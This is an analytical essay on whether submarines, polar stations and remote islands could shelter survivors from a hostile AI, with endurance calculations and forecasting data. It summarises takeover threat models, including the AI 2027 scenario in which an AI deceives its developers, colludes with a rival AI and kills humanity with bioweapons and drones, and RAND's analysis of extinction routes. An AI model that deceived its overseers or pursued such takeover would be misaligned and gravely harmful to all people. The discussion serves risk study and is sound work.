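# Nuclear submarines, remote islands and polar stations as ready-made refuges

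## What ready-made refuges are and what they would have to survive

In the study of global catastrophes, a refuge is a place whose occupants are especially likely to survive a catastrophe and could help humanity recover afterwards. Most writing on refuges concerns ones that someone would build for the purpose, such as a bunker with its own food supply. A ready-made refuge already exists for some other reason. Ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) are nuclear-powered vessels that carry long-range nuclear missiles. Their crews spend months under water because governments want weapons their enemies cannot find. Polar stations keep a small winter crew through the months when supply is difficult or impossible, mostly to do science. Some islanders live thousands of kilometres from any mainland because their ancestors settled there. Miners go to remote sites for the pay.

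None of them went there to escape artificial intelligence. Their isolation might protect them all the same if a hostile AI appeared, meaning an AI system outside human control whose actions kill people or threaten their survival, whether or not that is its aim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a way to see what a refuge could change in such a case. Write $C$ for an AI-driven catastrophe on the scale of a whole civilization, and $E$ for a permanent loss such as extinction. Then

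$$P(E) = P(C)\,P(E \mid C) + P(E \text{ without } C)$$

Prevention lowers $P(C)$, while a refuge can lower only $P(E \mid C)$, the chance that the catastrophe ends in permanent loss. A refuge also does little about a gradual loss of human control that involves no catastrophe. The paper also warns that a population alive on one date may still die out later, and that people should build the capacity to recover before a crisis. Ready-made refuges are attractive here because their occupants are already inside, but those occupants may not have what recovery requires.

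### Where the idea came from

The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, made the case for refuges from the statistics of disasters. His argument turns on how much people differ in their ability to withstand one. Let $T$ be the world's population and $S$ the severity of a disaster, counted in deaths. If everyone is equally vulnerable, deaths rise with severity until they reach $T$, and hardly any disaster stops just short of killing everyone. If people differ a great deal, through distance, stockpiles, health or military strength, Hanson lets the deaths $D$ level off:

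$$\frac{1}{D} = \frac{1}{S} + \frac{1}{T}, \quad\text{so the survivors number}\quad T - D = \frac{T^2}{S+T}$$

A disaster with $S$ equal to the whole population then leaves half of humanity alive, and one ten times as severe leaves an eleventh. Hanson uses a curve that roughly matches deaths in past wars and gets about a one in a thousand chance of extinction per year when everyone is alike. When people differ, the yearly chance that a disaster kills everyone falls below one in three million. The yearly chance that it leaves fewer than a hundred people, the number he assumes humanity needs, is one in 500,000. Refuges are a deliberate way to make people differ more. Hanson pictured "secret rooms deep in a mine", well stocked, with a way to watch the surface and block the entrance.

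The figures are illustrative, and Hanson calls his analysis crude. It also assumes that the threat does not seek out survivors, which matters a good deal for AI. Earthquakes cannot do this, and wars have rarely given anyone a reason to hunt down the last hundred people on a remote island. An adversary that searched for survivors would reduce the differences that keep people alive in Hanson's formula.

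In the same year, Jason Matheny wrote in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* that refuges on Earth might be more cost-effective than refuges in space. He knew of no self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied refuge meant to protect humanity from a range of possible extinction events. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Karim Jebari (2014) outlined an underground shelter for about 150 people of fertile age, with a small nuclear reactor, indoor farming and provisions for at least a few decades. Old mines and caves could serve as sites. Jebari wanted people living inside at all times, in shifts of a year or so, because the last arrivals could otherwise bring in a disease with a long incubation period. He used submarines as a benchmark for cost. An American Ohio-class ballistic missile submarine carries 155 people and cost about $2 billion.

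Nick Beckstead (2015) then raised existing settings as an objection to building new refuges. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, he reserved the word "refuge" for places designed as such and called submarines, government bunkers and isolated peoples "unintentional refuges". He reasoned that if these already provide some protection, a new bunker adds less than its advocates suppose. He also classed runaway AI as an overkill catastrophe, one so destructive that people in refuges die too.

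Alexey Turchin and Brian Patrick Green (2017), in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, proposed making the same submarines better refuges. Navies could add more women to the crews and stock seeds, books and survival equipment, at modest cost and without interrupting military duties. Later, a retiring Ohio-class boat could become a full-time refuge. They gave no derivation for their guess that submarine refuges would give humanity a 1 to 10 per cent chance of survival, depending on the event. Their follow-up, *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2019), took a similar approach to islands and named Antarctic stations and mines among the island-like places that deserve study.

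The most recent work on refuges ties them less closely to remoteness. *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2022) describes work by Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams that counted China and Western Australia as successful refuges during the first two years of COVID-19. Border controls can keep out a virus, but they would do much less against an AI that was already inside the country's computer networks, so the older interest in distance and concealment still makes sense for this kind of adversary.

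### Surface independence

*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) lists the qualities a good refuge needs, including secrecy, self-sufficiency, a continuous population and enough founders to repopulate the world. Its "gold standard" is surface independence, which means living without air, food, water or energy drawn from the Earth's surface. A refuge could achieve this underground, under water or in space. The four ready-made settings compare as follows.

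| Setting | Air | Water | Energy | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile submarine | Oxygen from seawater; chemical removal of carbon dioxide | Desalinated seawater | Nuclear reactor | Stores from port |
| Polar station | Outside air | Mostly melted snow or ice | Mostly delivered fuel | Mostly delivered stores |
| Remote island | Outside air | Rain, streams, wells | Local sources and delivered fuel | Farming, fishing, imports |
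| Remote mine | Outside air, with fans for the tunnels | Local sources, with pumps | Grid power or delivered fuel | Deliveries |

Only the submarine qualifies, and Turchin and Green put its present limit at three to four months. They count islands as a partial case, cut off from the mainland but still open to ships and aircraft. A working mine, though underground, does not qualify, because it needs air from above and its workers commonly sleep in a camp on the surface. Rock also warms by roughly 25°C for each kilometre of depth, so people sealed in a deep chamber would have to get rid of heat as well as find air. A submarine can easily shed heat into the cold water around it.

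Independence from the surface matters more in some catastrophes than in others. Depending on the surface may be fatal if a pathogen or poison fills the air or smoke ruins the harvests, but breathing outside air on an island does no harm if armed drones are attacking people in cities. Surface independence is also different from the ability to support people for a long time. Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean with a scientific station of about 45 people, has no surface independence, yet Turchin and Green judge that the islands could feed a small population for a long time, partly because some 3,000 sheep live there.

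### Endurance

Endurance is how long a setting can keep its people alive with no deliveries from outside. Whichever necessity fails first sets it. For each necessity, the calculation is

$$\text{days} = \frac{\text{usable stock}}{\text{daily consumption} - \text{daily local production}}$$

A refuge can last only until it runs out of any one necessity, or until its equipment fails if that happens sooner. A necessity sets no limit while local production at least matches consumption. Usable supplies exclude spoiled food and fuel that nobody can get out of the tank.

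Suppose a polar station houses 20 people and holds 9,000 kg of food. The crew eats 40 kg a day and a small greenhouse yields 4 kg a day, so the food lasts 9,000 ÷ (40 − 4) = 250 days. The station also has 120,000 litres of fuel. It needs the equivalent of 500 litres a day, of which a wind turbine supplies 100, so the fuel lasts 120,000 ÷ (500 − 100) = 300 days. Snow provides plenty of water, though melting it takes energy. The station can therefore last 250 days, because food runs out first.

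If the crew now cuts its rations to 30 kg a day, the food lasts 346 days, but endurance rises only to 300 days because the fuel runs out first. If the only generator breaks on day 200 and nobody has the part to repair it, the station may become uninhabitable with months of fuel still in the tanks. Estimates that count only food, or only a reactor's fuel, can therefore mislead badly.

In any real setting, the necessities depend on one another. Melting snow for water and running a greenhouse, for example, both take power. How long supplies last also depends on the number of people. A summer staff trapped by a sudden disaster would quickly use up stores meant for a much smaller winter crew.

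### Visibility

A setting can have years of supplies and still be easy to find. Visibility, meaning how exposed a setting is, comes in three degrees.

At the lowest degree of exposure, a refuge's location is on record. An AI could find the Amundsen–Scott station at the South Pole in any atlas, without using a satellite. At the next degree, someone who sends sensors to the right area can detect the place or its people. Germany used remote islands as secret bases during the Second World War, and Turchin and Green note that the Allies later sent cruisers to Kerguelen to check whether Germans were hiding there. The Allies knew where the island was but had to go there to find out who was on it. At the highest degree, an observer can track the target continuously, as with a cargo ship that broadcasts its position by radio.

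These degrees differ little for a building, because a station on record last year is in the same place today, but they differ greatly for a submarine. A submarine's home port is on record, but its patrol area is secret, and any detection is soon out of date. A day after it is detected, a boat moving at 5 knots (about 9 km an hour) can be anywhere within some 220 km of that point, an area of roughly 150,000 square kilometres. To attack it, an adversary must strike at once, keep track of it, or find it again.

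### Three adversaries

How much endurance and visibility matter depends on what the survivors face. Three kinds of hypothetical adversary cover most cases.

The mildest case is a limited AI disaster, in which AI sets off a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or runaway weapons, but no AI keeps lasting control of the world afterwards. Turchin and Green imagine a computer virus with elements of AI that turns cars, household robots and military drones against people, then dies out once energy and manufacturing fail. In their island paper, a drone army attacks indiscriminately after a wrong command or an infection, until it runs out of battery power, fuel or ammunition. People on an island without robots might never encounter the drones. Survivors of a limited disaster mainly need to outlast the danger and the collapse that follows, so endurance matters more than concealment. A pandemic could last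 much longer than a drone attack, though, and the first supply ship might bring the disease to the refuge.

A more dangerous adversary would control satellites and communication networks but still depend on existing industry. It could read the records, study images of every station and island, and perhaps redirect ships or missiles. But its computers would rely on power stations, factories and spare parts that it had not built, and many of those plants would need human workers. Destroying the society around it could cut off its own supplies, and it could not easily replace the aircraft it sent to remote islands. The survivors' prospects would then depend on how visible they were and whether finding them was worth the resources.

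AI agents had broken into companies' computer systems by 2026, but nothing on record comes close to control of global sensing. That would require holding many separate civilian and military systems, in several countries, against operators trying to take them back.

The most serious case is an AI that builds its own growing industry, with robots that mine, manufacture and make more robots. Limits on its resources would not protect anyone for long. A search of the oceans that was beyond its means one year might be easy a decade later, and an island with too little of value to be worth visiting might become a site for power plants. Its industry could also kill people without the AI looking for them, by altering the air, the sea or the climate. Long-lasting supplies would give survivors more time, but the AI would grow stronger as those supplies ran down, and unless something stopped it, their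 survival would come to depend on its goals.

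## Opposed views on whether isolated people would survive a hostile AI

Few writers have asked how a submarine crew or a polar station would fare against a hostile AI. The debate is mostly about whether an AI could kill everyone, and it includes remote people because they would be the hardest to reach. Some writers expect that an AI able to destroy civilization could also kill anyone in a refuge. Others think people are too numerous and scattered for an AI to kill them all. Turchin and Green take a middle position. They think refuges would be useless against a hostile superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, but that submarines could save lives in a limited AI disaster.

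### Why refuges might fail

Beckstead describes building a refuge as a bet on three conditions. A global catastrophe must occur, the people inside must survive its initial phase, and those survivors must have advantages that let them help civilization recover when people outside could not manage it alone. Write $C$ for the catastrophe, $S$ for the survival of the people in the refuge and $R$ for their making the difference to recovery. The chance that the refuge pays off is then

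$$P(C)\,P(S \mid C)\,P(R \mid C, S)$$

If any one factor is small, the whole product is small. Beckstead reviewed the catastrophes other writers had proposed and concluded that most fail on one of the last two factors. Earthquakes and hurricanes are "underkill", because so many people survive outside that nobody needs the refuge. Gamma-ray bursts and severe climate change do such lasting damage that people leaving a refuge would find a world that still could not support them. His overkill class contains runaway AI, alien invasion and self-replicating nanomachines that consume the living world. The most promising cases left for refuges are food crises and social collapse, in which a refuge might keep a small group fed and organized.

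His reasoning about AI is brief. He writes that such powerful hostile forces "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors", but does not explain how they would find them. Elsewhere in the same paper, he treats isolation as considerable protection. He cites an estimate of more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples and argues that even an engineered pandemic would reach them all only if someone made a special effort, such as flying over their land with crop-dusting equipment. The overkill label therefore depends on an AI being able and willing to make such an effort everywhere.

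Although Turchin and Green propose submarines as refuges, they accept this classification. They call malicious superintelligence "always overkill" and concede that submarines, a twentieth-century technology, offer little defence against the gravest risks from biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI.

Neither paper traces how an AI would reach such a position. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) does so in a scenario with two alternative endings. In the "race" ending, an American company keeps using an AI system despite signs that it is working against its developers. The system designs a successor loyal to it, and the successor wins officials' trust by being extremely useful. The American and Chinese governments let their AIs run special economic zones, where robots build factories and more robots, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. The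 two countries' AIs then agree on a joint replacement for themselves, and people mistake the agreement for a peace settlement.

In the scenario, the robot economy has filled the zones on land and large parts of the ocean by early 2030. In mid-2030 the AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as "preppers in bunkers, sailors on submarines".

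In the scenario, the AI attacks only once it has no rival and no longer needs human workers. By then, its factories occupy part of the ocean where the submarines are hiding. The scenario's self-sufficient robot economy doubles in size about once a year, so it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$). A search that would have taken its entire output at the start would then take about a tenth of one per cent.

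*AI 2027* is a story, and it mentions the survivors in only part of one sentence, which doesn't explain how drones would find a submerged submarine. Kokotajlo and his co-authors compare guessing a hostile AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and in their other ending people stay in control. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any work a person can, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. The scenario makes an overkill catastrophe easier to picture but does little to show how likely one is.

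### Why dispersal might save some people

The opposing argument starts from geography. People live in deserts, in jungles and on islands, and they depend on the outside world to very different degrees, so any one method of killing would probably miss some of them. To cause extinction, the AI would then have to deal with the remaining groups one by one, while humanity would need only a small remnant to survive. Suppose there are $n$ isolated groups and each independently has a chance $q$ of escaping. The chance that at least one escapes is

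$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If 100 groups each have a 1 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 63 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the figure rises to above 99.99 per cent. But both figures assume that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If an AI has a method that finds everyone, all the groups die, and having 100 of them is no better than having one.

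The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, put numbers on the question. It brought together 89 experts on various risks and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. They debated in teams and wrote down their reasons. The tournament counted it as extinction if AI killed everyone or cut the world's population to fewer than 5,000. A survey afterwards asked how likely human extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070. These were the median answers:

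| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 (all forecasters) | 0.38% | 3% |
| The same forecast, survey respondents only | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Several teams cited remote populations as a reason for low estimates. One pointed to the two million inhabitants of the Sahara and to the roughly ten thousand people in uncontacted tribes, who alone would number twice the tournament's threshold. Another doubted that an AI would put resources into searching every small island for people who posed no threat to it. Forecasters with higher estimates replied that an AI could invent weapons nobody has thought of, or could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of its industry.

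The threshold of 5,000 survivors makes these forecasts less informative about submarines than about islands. Turchin and Green counted around 38 ballistic missile submarines in the world's navies and guessed that about half of all nuclear submarines are at sea at any time. Half of the 38 would carry about 2,900 people if each had a crew the size of an Ohio-class submarine's, so the tournament would still count humanity as extinct if they were the only survivors.

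The forecasts also give a rough estimate of $P(E \mid C)$, the chance that an AI catastrophe ends in extinction. Superforecasters put the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13 per cent. Dividing their 0.38 per cent forecast for extinction by this figure gives about 18 per cent, so they seem to have expected more than 5,000 people to survive in about four out of five such catastrophes. The experts' figures imply a higher chance of extinction. These estimates are only suggestive, because dividing medians from separate questions does not give an exact conditional probability, and a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity may be much milder than the collapse of civilization.

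No question was specifically about the chance that remote people would survive once an AI was already killing everyone else. A forecaster could give a low estimate because they expected AI to come late, to be harmless, or to miss people on islands. The experts were also not a neutral sample, since about 42 per cent had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is phrased. Among members of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 per cent with one phrasing and 1 in 15 million with another.

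Both groups made these forecasts in 2022 and have since proved too cautious about the pace of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a 2025 follow-up by the tournament's organizers, compared predictions with results on the first 38 questions to reach their dates. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress that occurred, and experts 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 per cent likely and experts 8.6 per cent.

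*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar result in an earlier experiment, which the researcher Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress by the widest margin. Machine-learning researchers had improved their predictions by the second year, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

These errors weaken one reason for expecting survival, the belief that dangerous AI is a long way off. They weaken the argument from dispersal less, since superforecasters gave extinction only a 1 per cent chance by 2100 even if AGI arrives by 2070. But people who underestimated how fast AI would improve may also have underestimated what it could do to an island. Track records do not help in choosing between the two groups, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy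 on the early questions and views about long-term risk.

### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases

RAND, an American research organization known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, examined the dispersal argument one weapon at a time. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist there, described the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). He and two colleagues tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

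They concluded that nuclear weapons would not be enough to kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. The explosions could not hit everyone directly. Burning the most fuel-rich places on Earth would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

Vermeer found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, and an AI could spread them around the world quickly. The "key limitation", in his words, is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way. A submarine crew on patrol or a winter crew in Antarctica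 would already be isolated before anyone noticed the outbreak.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's argument that the AI would need to take "follow-up actions to reach isolated groups" after the people who maintained its power supply and data centres had died. The RAND team expected that the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly have shut down by then. They could not determine whether a pandemic of this kind is a likely extinction risk, or rule it out.

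Isolation would not protect anyone from the third method, geoengineering. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, so the AI would not have to find anyone. Turchin and Green suggest that a submarine could wait out temporary extreme heat in deep water, but no crew can wait for centuries. RAND called this a true extinction threat but noted that it was unclear what an AI would add to it.

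According to Vermeer's article in Scientific American, an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes: the goal of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and the ability to keep running without human support. The last matters most to remote people, because an AI without it might fail before reaching them. RAND also considered combined attacks. The Sociable reports that a pathogen might not have to be more than 99 per cent lethal if nuclear strikes on the surviving population centres followed. A small group of survivors would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

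A month later, the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objected that an AI in control of the world would not have to rely on a single weapon. It could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a few people build weapons under some pretext. The Observatory cites historical genocides as proof that whoever holds power over a population can easily kill it, even with simple technology. An AI could also take its time, because once people had lost control, they would probably not regain it.

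The comparison with genocide is weak for refuges, because those victims mostly lived in territory the killers controlled, whereas an AI could not give orders to a submerged crew or an island village until it had reached them. The point about time is much stronger, because RAND's isolated groups have a chance only in that the AI must reach them before its own infrastructure fails, and an AI that can maintain itself has no such deadline. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether the AI could keep running long enough to kill remote people than about how hard they are to kill.

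Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a different case for survival in July 2025, in a reply to *AI 2027*. He objected that in the scenario the leading AI's abilities grow rapidly while everyone else's defences barely improve. If the strongest AI could cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argued, the second strongest could fit buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps by then. The scenario also includes cures for most diseases by the end of 2029, which ought to make its population harder to wipe out with a pathogen.

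Buterin's argument requires the defenders' AI to be on their side, but in the scenario the American and Chinese systems collude. Better defences would also help cities more than remote places, because a polar station has only the equipment that the last ship or aircraft brought. Its crew would benefit mainly if defenders elsewhere stopped the AI from winning or kept it too busy to look for the station.

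### Refuges in a limited AI disaster

Turchin and Green exclude superintelligence from their case for submarines. Their case requires that AI-driven weapons depend on supplies that the disaster cuts off, that isolated people can stay out of reach until those supplies run out, and that the land is habitable afterwards.

Their scenario of a virus in a robot army meets these conditions. Hostile cars and drones need electricity, spare parts and factories, so the more thoroughly they wreck the society around them, the sooner they stop working. A military submarine could meanwhile wait in deep, remote water. Its crew also spends much of the time out of contact with outside networks, which gives a computer virus fewer chances to get aboard, so Turchin and Green advise limiting a refuge submarine's internet connection.

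They do not estimate how long the attack would last, though this could decide whether a submarine's crew survived. Drones that depended on the public electricity grid might stop within weeks. If some could recharge from solar panels, or if an automated factory kept making more, they might still be active when the crew ran short of food after three or four months.

People could also cause a limited disaster deliberately. In September 2026 researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned publicly that rogue superintelligence could destroy humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which reported the warning, described experts as worried about people both losing control of AI and using it as a weapon. Someone could use AI to design a biological weapon and start a pandemic without any AI taking control. Nobody would then be searching for the survivors, and distance would protect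 them much as in a natural outbreak.

Beckstead's third condition is hard to meet here, because a pandemic that misses refuges will probably miss many other people as well, and they may not need the refuge's help. Turchin and Green answer that he underestimates new biotechnology, which might allow an attacker to release several pathogens at once. They agree that most survivors would probably be on land. A disaster that killed 999 people in every 1,000 would still leave about eight million. But those people would be scattered and unprepared, and Turchin and Green hope that a trained and organized crew could bring them together. Beckstead also considers isolation and coordination the most promising benefits of a refuge. The hope is more plausible for a crew trained for this work than for a navy crew trained only to run a submarine and its missiles.

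Refuges would matter most if disasters of intermediate size were common. Turchin and Green tried to estimate how common they are from asteroid impacts, which they admit are an imperfect guide. An asteroid 10 km across strikes about 30 times less often than one of 1 km, and one of 100 km about 30 times less often again. If submarines could help after a 10 km impact, then roughly 97 per cent of impacts are too small for refuges to matter, 3 per cent are in the range where refuges could help, and 0.1 per cent would kill even the people in refuges. On these figures, refuges would be useful about 30 times as often as they would be overwhelmed.

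AI disasters may well follow a different pattern. Unlike an asteroid, an AI that won an early struggle could grow stronger, using the computers and factories it captured to win the next one. People might contain most attempts early and lose completely to the rest, with few disasters of intermediate severity. Turchin and Green acknowledge that some catastrophes do not fit their distribution. They add that most people in AI safety consider superintelligence both more probable and more dangerous than a virus in a robot army. If that majority is right, a submarine protects its crew mainly against the less likely kind of AI disaster.

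### Where the views divide

How long each setting could support its people without supplies may decide who survives a limited disaster. Against an AI that keeps control, lasting longer helps only if people elsewhere can use the time to defeat it.

Beckstead's overkill class and *AI 2027* both assume that a hostile AI would find isolated people, while some of the tournament's forecasters thought a search would take too many resources. Neither side worked through what a search would involve.

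It is unclear whether an AI would act against people it had found. RAND assumed that the AI aimed to cause human extinction, in order to test whether it would have the means. In *AI 2027*, the AI kills people because they are in the way of its expansion. That reason applies less obviously to 20 scientists on an ice sheet, at least until the AI expands there.

Sources differ on how many survivors would be needed to rebuild. The tournament set its threshold at 5,000 people and Vermeer speaks of a few thousand, but Hanson assumed that 100 would be enough. Turchin and Green think a single submarine crew could be enough, though they do not guarantee it.

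## How long a ballistic missile submarine could last

The longest submarine dive Turchin and Green knew of in 2017 had lasted three months. British crews now stay down for twice as long. On 15 November 2026 HMS Vengeance, one of Britain's four ballistic missile submarines, returned to Faslane in Scotland after 217 days. Euronews' *217-day underwater patrol of UK's nuclear submarine HMS Vengeance worries experts* (2026) reports that the crew had almost no contact with the outside world during that time.

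Patrols of 80 days used to be normal. In Forces News' *Are record-breaking patrols pushing Royal Navy submarine crews to breaking point?* (2026), Zane Utley, a former chef on Vengeance, recalls a record of 131 days in about 2018 and another of 142 soon afterwards. HMS Vanguard reached 204 days in March 2025 and 205 in April 2026. According to Navy Lookout's *Royal Navy Vanguard-class submarine comes home after breaking the record* (2025), eight patrols in a row had lasted more than five months by 2025.

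UK Defence Journal's *The crisis behind Britain's record-breaking submarine patrols* attributes the long patrols to a maintenance backlog. When one boat is late out of the dockyard, another has to stay at sea to cover for it. The patrols show that the machinery for air, water and power can run for seven months. They are weaker evidence about how long food lasts, because a boat may take on supplies partway through without the navy announcing it.

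### Boats at sea

Turchin and Green's count of about 38 ballistic missile submarines is roughly a decade old. It included all 18 American Ohio-class boats, although the US Navy had already rebuilt four of them to carry cruise missiles instead. Today there are a little over 40 ballistic missile submarines: 14 American, about a dozen Russian, at least six Chinese, four British, four French, and two or three Indian.

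Only the boats already at sea would have their crews sealed inside when a catastrophe began. Britain always keeps one on patrol. Nukewatch's *Royal Navy Vanguard class nuclear armed submarine movements* (2026), a log by campaigners who watch the base, records a second boat in a long refit and the other two usually in port. A boat returning from patrol needs several months of repairs, then about a month of exercises before it can go out again. In October 2026 the campaigners counted three British boats at sea at once, which they called very rare.

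American boats spend more of their time at sea because each has two crews that take turns. They average 77 days at sea and 35 in port, so they are at sea 69 per cent of the time. Nine or ten of the 14 could be out together if none were in for longer repairs. With one British boat, one French boat and a few from Russia and China, there are probably 12 to 15 at sea on an ordinary day. Turchin and Green's table of costs is based on only 10 boats and about 1,000 people. The Royal Navy (2026) gives a crew of 140 for its boats, compared with 155 on an Ohio, so a dozen boats would hold between 1,500 and 2,000 people.

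### Power, air and water

Reactor fuel would be the crew's smallest supply problem. Turchin and Green expect an Ohio-class submarine's reactor to run for 15 to 20 years on one load of fuel, and the reactor of its successor, the Columbia class, to run for 40 to 50. The Royal Navy, quoted in EurAsian Times' *‘Serious Loss Of Life’ Feared By Medics*, says the range of its newest attack submarines is limited only by the food on board.

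Electricity from the reactor makes the oxygen. A current passed through purified water splits it into oxygen, which goes into the boat's air, and hydrogen, which goes overboard:

$$2\,\text{H}_2\text{O} \rightarrow 2\,\text{H}_2 + \text{O}_2$$

A person uses roughly 0.84 kg of oxygen a day, so a crew of 140 needs about 118 kg, which can be made by electrolysis from about 130 litres of water. This takes around 30 kilowatts from a power plant that produces many megawatts. Fresh water also comes from the sea, by distillation or by forcing seawater through fine membranes, so the raw material for both oxygen and fresh water does not run out.

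A nuclear submarine normally removes carbon dioxide from its air with an amine solution, which absorbs the gas when cool and releases it when heated. Pumps push the gas into the sea, and the solution is reused. It breaks down slowly and needs topping up, but this takes far less room than the supply Turchin and Green describe. They say that submarines use chemicals the crew cannot renew, and that several years' supply would weigh many tonnes. That is true of lithium hydroxide, which crews keep for emergencies. It absorbs slightly less than its own weight of carbon dioxide, and 155 people breathe out about 155 kg a day, so a year's supply would weigh some 60 tonnes.

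All of these systems wear out. Pumps need new seals, membranes clog, filters fill up, and the cells that make oxygen have a limited life. The systems also share one reactor. If it shut down and the crew could not restart it, they would be left with batteries, a diesel generator that needs air from the surface, and emergency stocks of oxygen and lithium hydroxide. Turchin and Green want a second reactor in any submarine built from scratch as a refuge.

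### Food on an armed patrol

Utley says the freezer on Vengeance holds 90 days of food. An opinion article in the UK Defence Journal also gives about 90 days as the usual load for a British ship or submarine, though fresh produce lasts only two or three weeks. Navy Leaders' *Royal Navy Nuclear Sub Sets 204-Day Patrol Record* (2025) cites reports that the designers allowed for three to four months.

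None of these figures fits a patrol of 217 days. Ninety days' food spread over that time would give each person 41 per cent of a normal ration, and the crew would have come home starving. Vengeance must either have sailed with much more food than its freezer holds, with tins and dry goods stacked wherever there was room, or have taken on food at sea. Navy Lookout has speculated that six-month patrols rely on a delivery partway through, perhaps at night in sheltered water. If so, 217 days overstates how long the boat could have lasted without resupply.

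*Crew members on Royal Navy nuclear submarine left with 'low supplies'* (Evans, 2024) relays an account, first published in The Sun, of a submarine on a six-month patrol that could not resupply at sea as planned. According to the account, the crew handed in their chocolate and sweets, the ship's snack shop closed for fear of hoarding, and off-duty sailors were ordered to sleep to burn fewer calories. Medical staff reportedly feared deaths because tired people were losing concentration or falling asleep on critical duties. The Royal Navy denied any shortage and said the crew had a balanced diet throughout. Kefford, a journalist who worked on the story, maintains that they went hungry.

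If the account is right, hunger endangers a submarine well before anyone starves, because the crew has to stay alert enough to run a reactor and control the boat's depth. Halving rations to make the food last twice as long is therefore riskier on a submarine than on an island.

Supplies also depend on when the catastrophe comes. Suppose a boat sails with food for $D$ days at full rations and is $t$ days into its patrol when deliveries end. If the crew then eats a fraction $r$ of the normal ration, the food lasts another

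$$\frac{D - t}{r}\ \text{days}$$

With food for 210 days, a crew that cuts its rations to 70 per cent after 100 days at sea could last another 157 days, while a crew already out for 200 days would have two weeks left on the same rations. An armed submarine on patrol today might therefore last from a couple of weeks to seven or eight months. In Turchin and Green's scenario of a virus in a robot army, a submarine at the upper end of that range could wait about twice as long as they assumed for the drones to run out of power and parts.

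Better packing would let a submarine carry more food. In 2011 the chef Heston Blumenthal showed the captain of HMS Turbulent, a British attack submarine, that the ingredients for one crew meal, which covered a mess table, would fit in one large box if cooks vacuum-sealed them beforehand. According to the UK Defence Journal, this could stretch 90 days of stores to 180. The captain sent a report up the chain of command, but the navy shelved it.

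### The five-year calculation

Turchin and Green's estimate of five years is for a different boat, an Ohio without its missiles. They take the weight of all 24 missiles, load the same weight of supplies, and allow each of the 155 crew 5 kg a day:

$$\frac{24 \times 59{,}000\ \text{kg}}{155 \times 5\ \text{kg per day}} \approx 1{,}827\ \text{days}$$

The 5 kg includes 1.7 kg of food, which is NASA's ration. The rest is medicine, clothing, spare parts and survival equipment. Turchin and Green think 2 or 3 kg might be enough.

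The sum is correct, but an Ohio no longer has 24 working tubes. To comply with the New START treaty with Russia, the US Navy disabled four on each boat, leaving 20. The treaty expired in February 2026, so the navy may reopen the disabled tubes, but 20 is the safer figure.

Volume is a bigger problem. A Trident missile is 2.11 metres across and 13.4 metres long, and fills about 47 cubic metres. At 59 tonnes it is denser than water, because most of it is solid rocket fuel. Boxed food, clothing and machine parts pack much more loosely. Assuming they average half a tonne per cubic metre, which is not a pessimistic figure, they would fill the tubes long before they matched the weight of the missiles.

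| What the tubes hold (crew of 155) | Used per person per day | Lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 24 tubes, same weight as the missiles | 5 kg | 1,827 days |
| 20 tubes, same weight as the missiles | 5 kg | 1,523 days |
| 24 tubes of mixed supplies, limited by volume | 5 kg | 726 days |
| 20 tubes of mixed supplies, limited by volume | 5 kg | 605 days |
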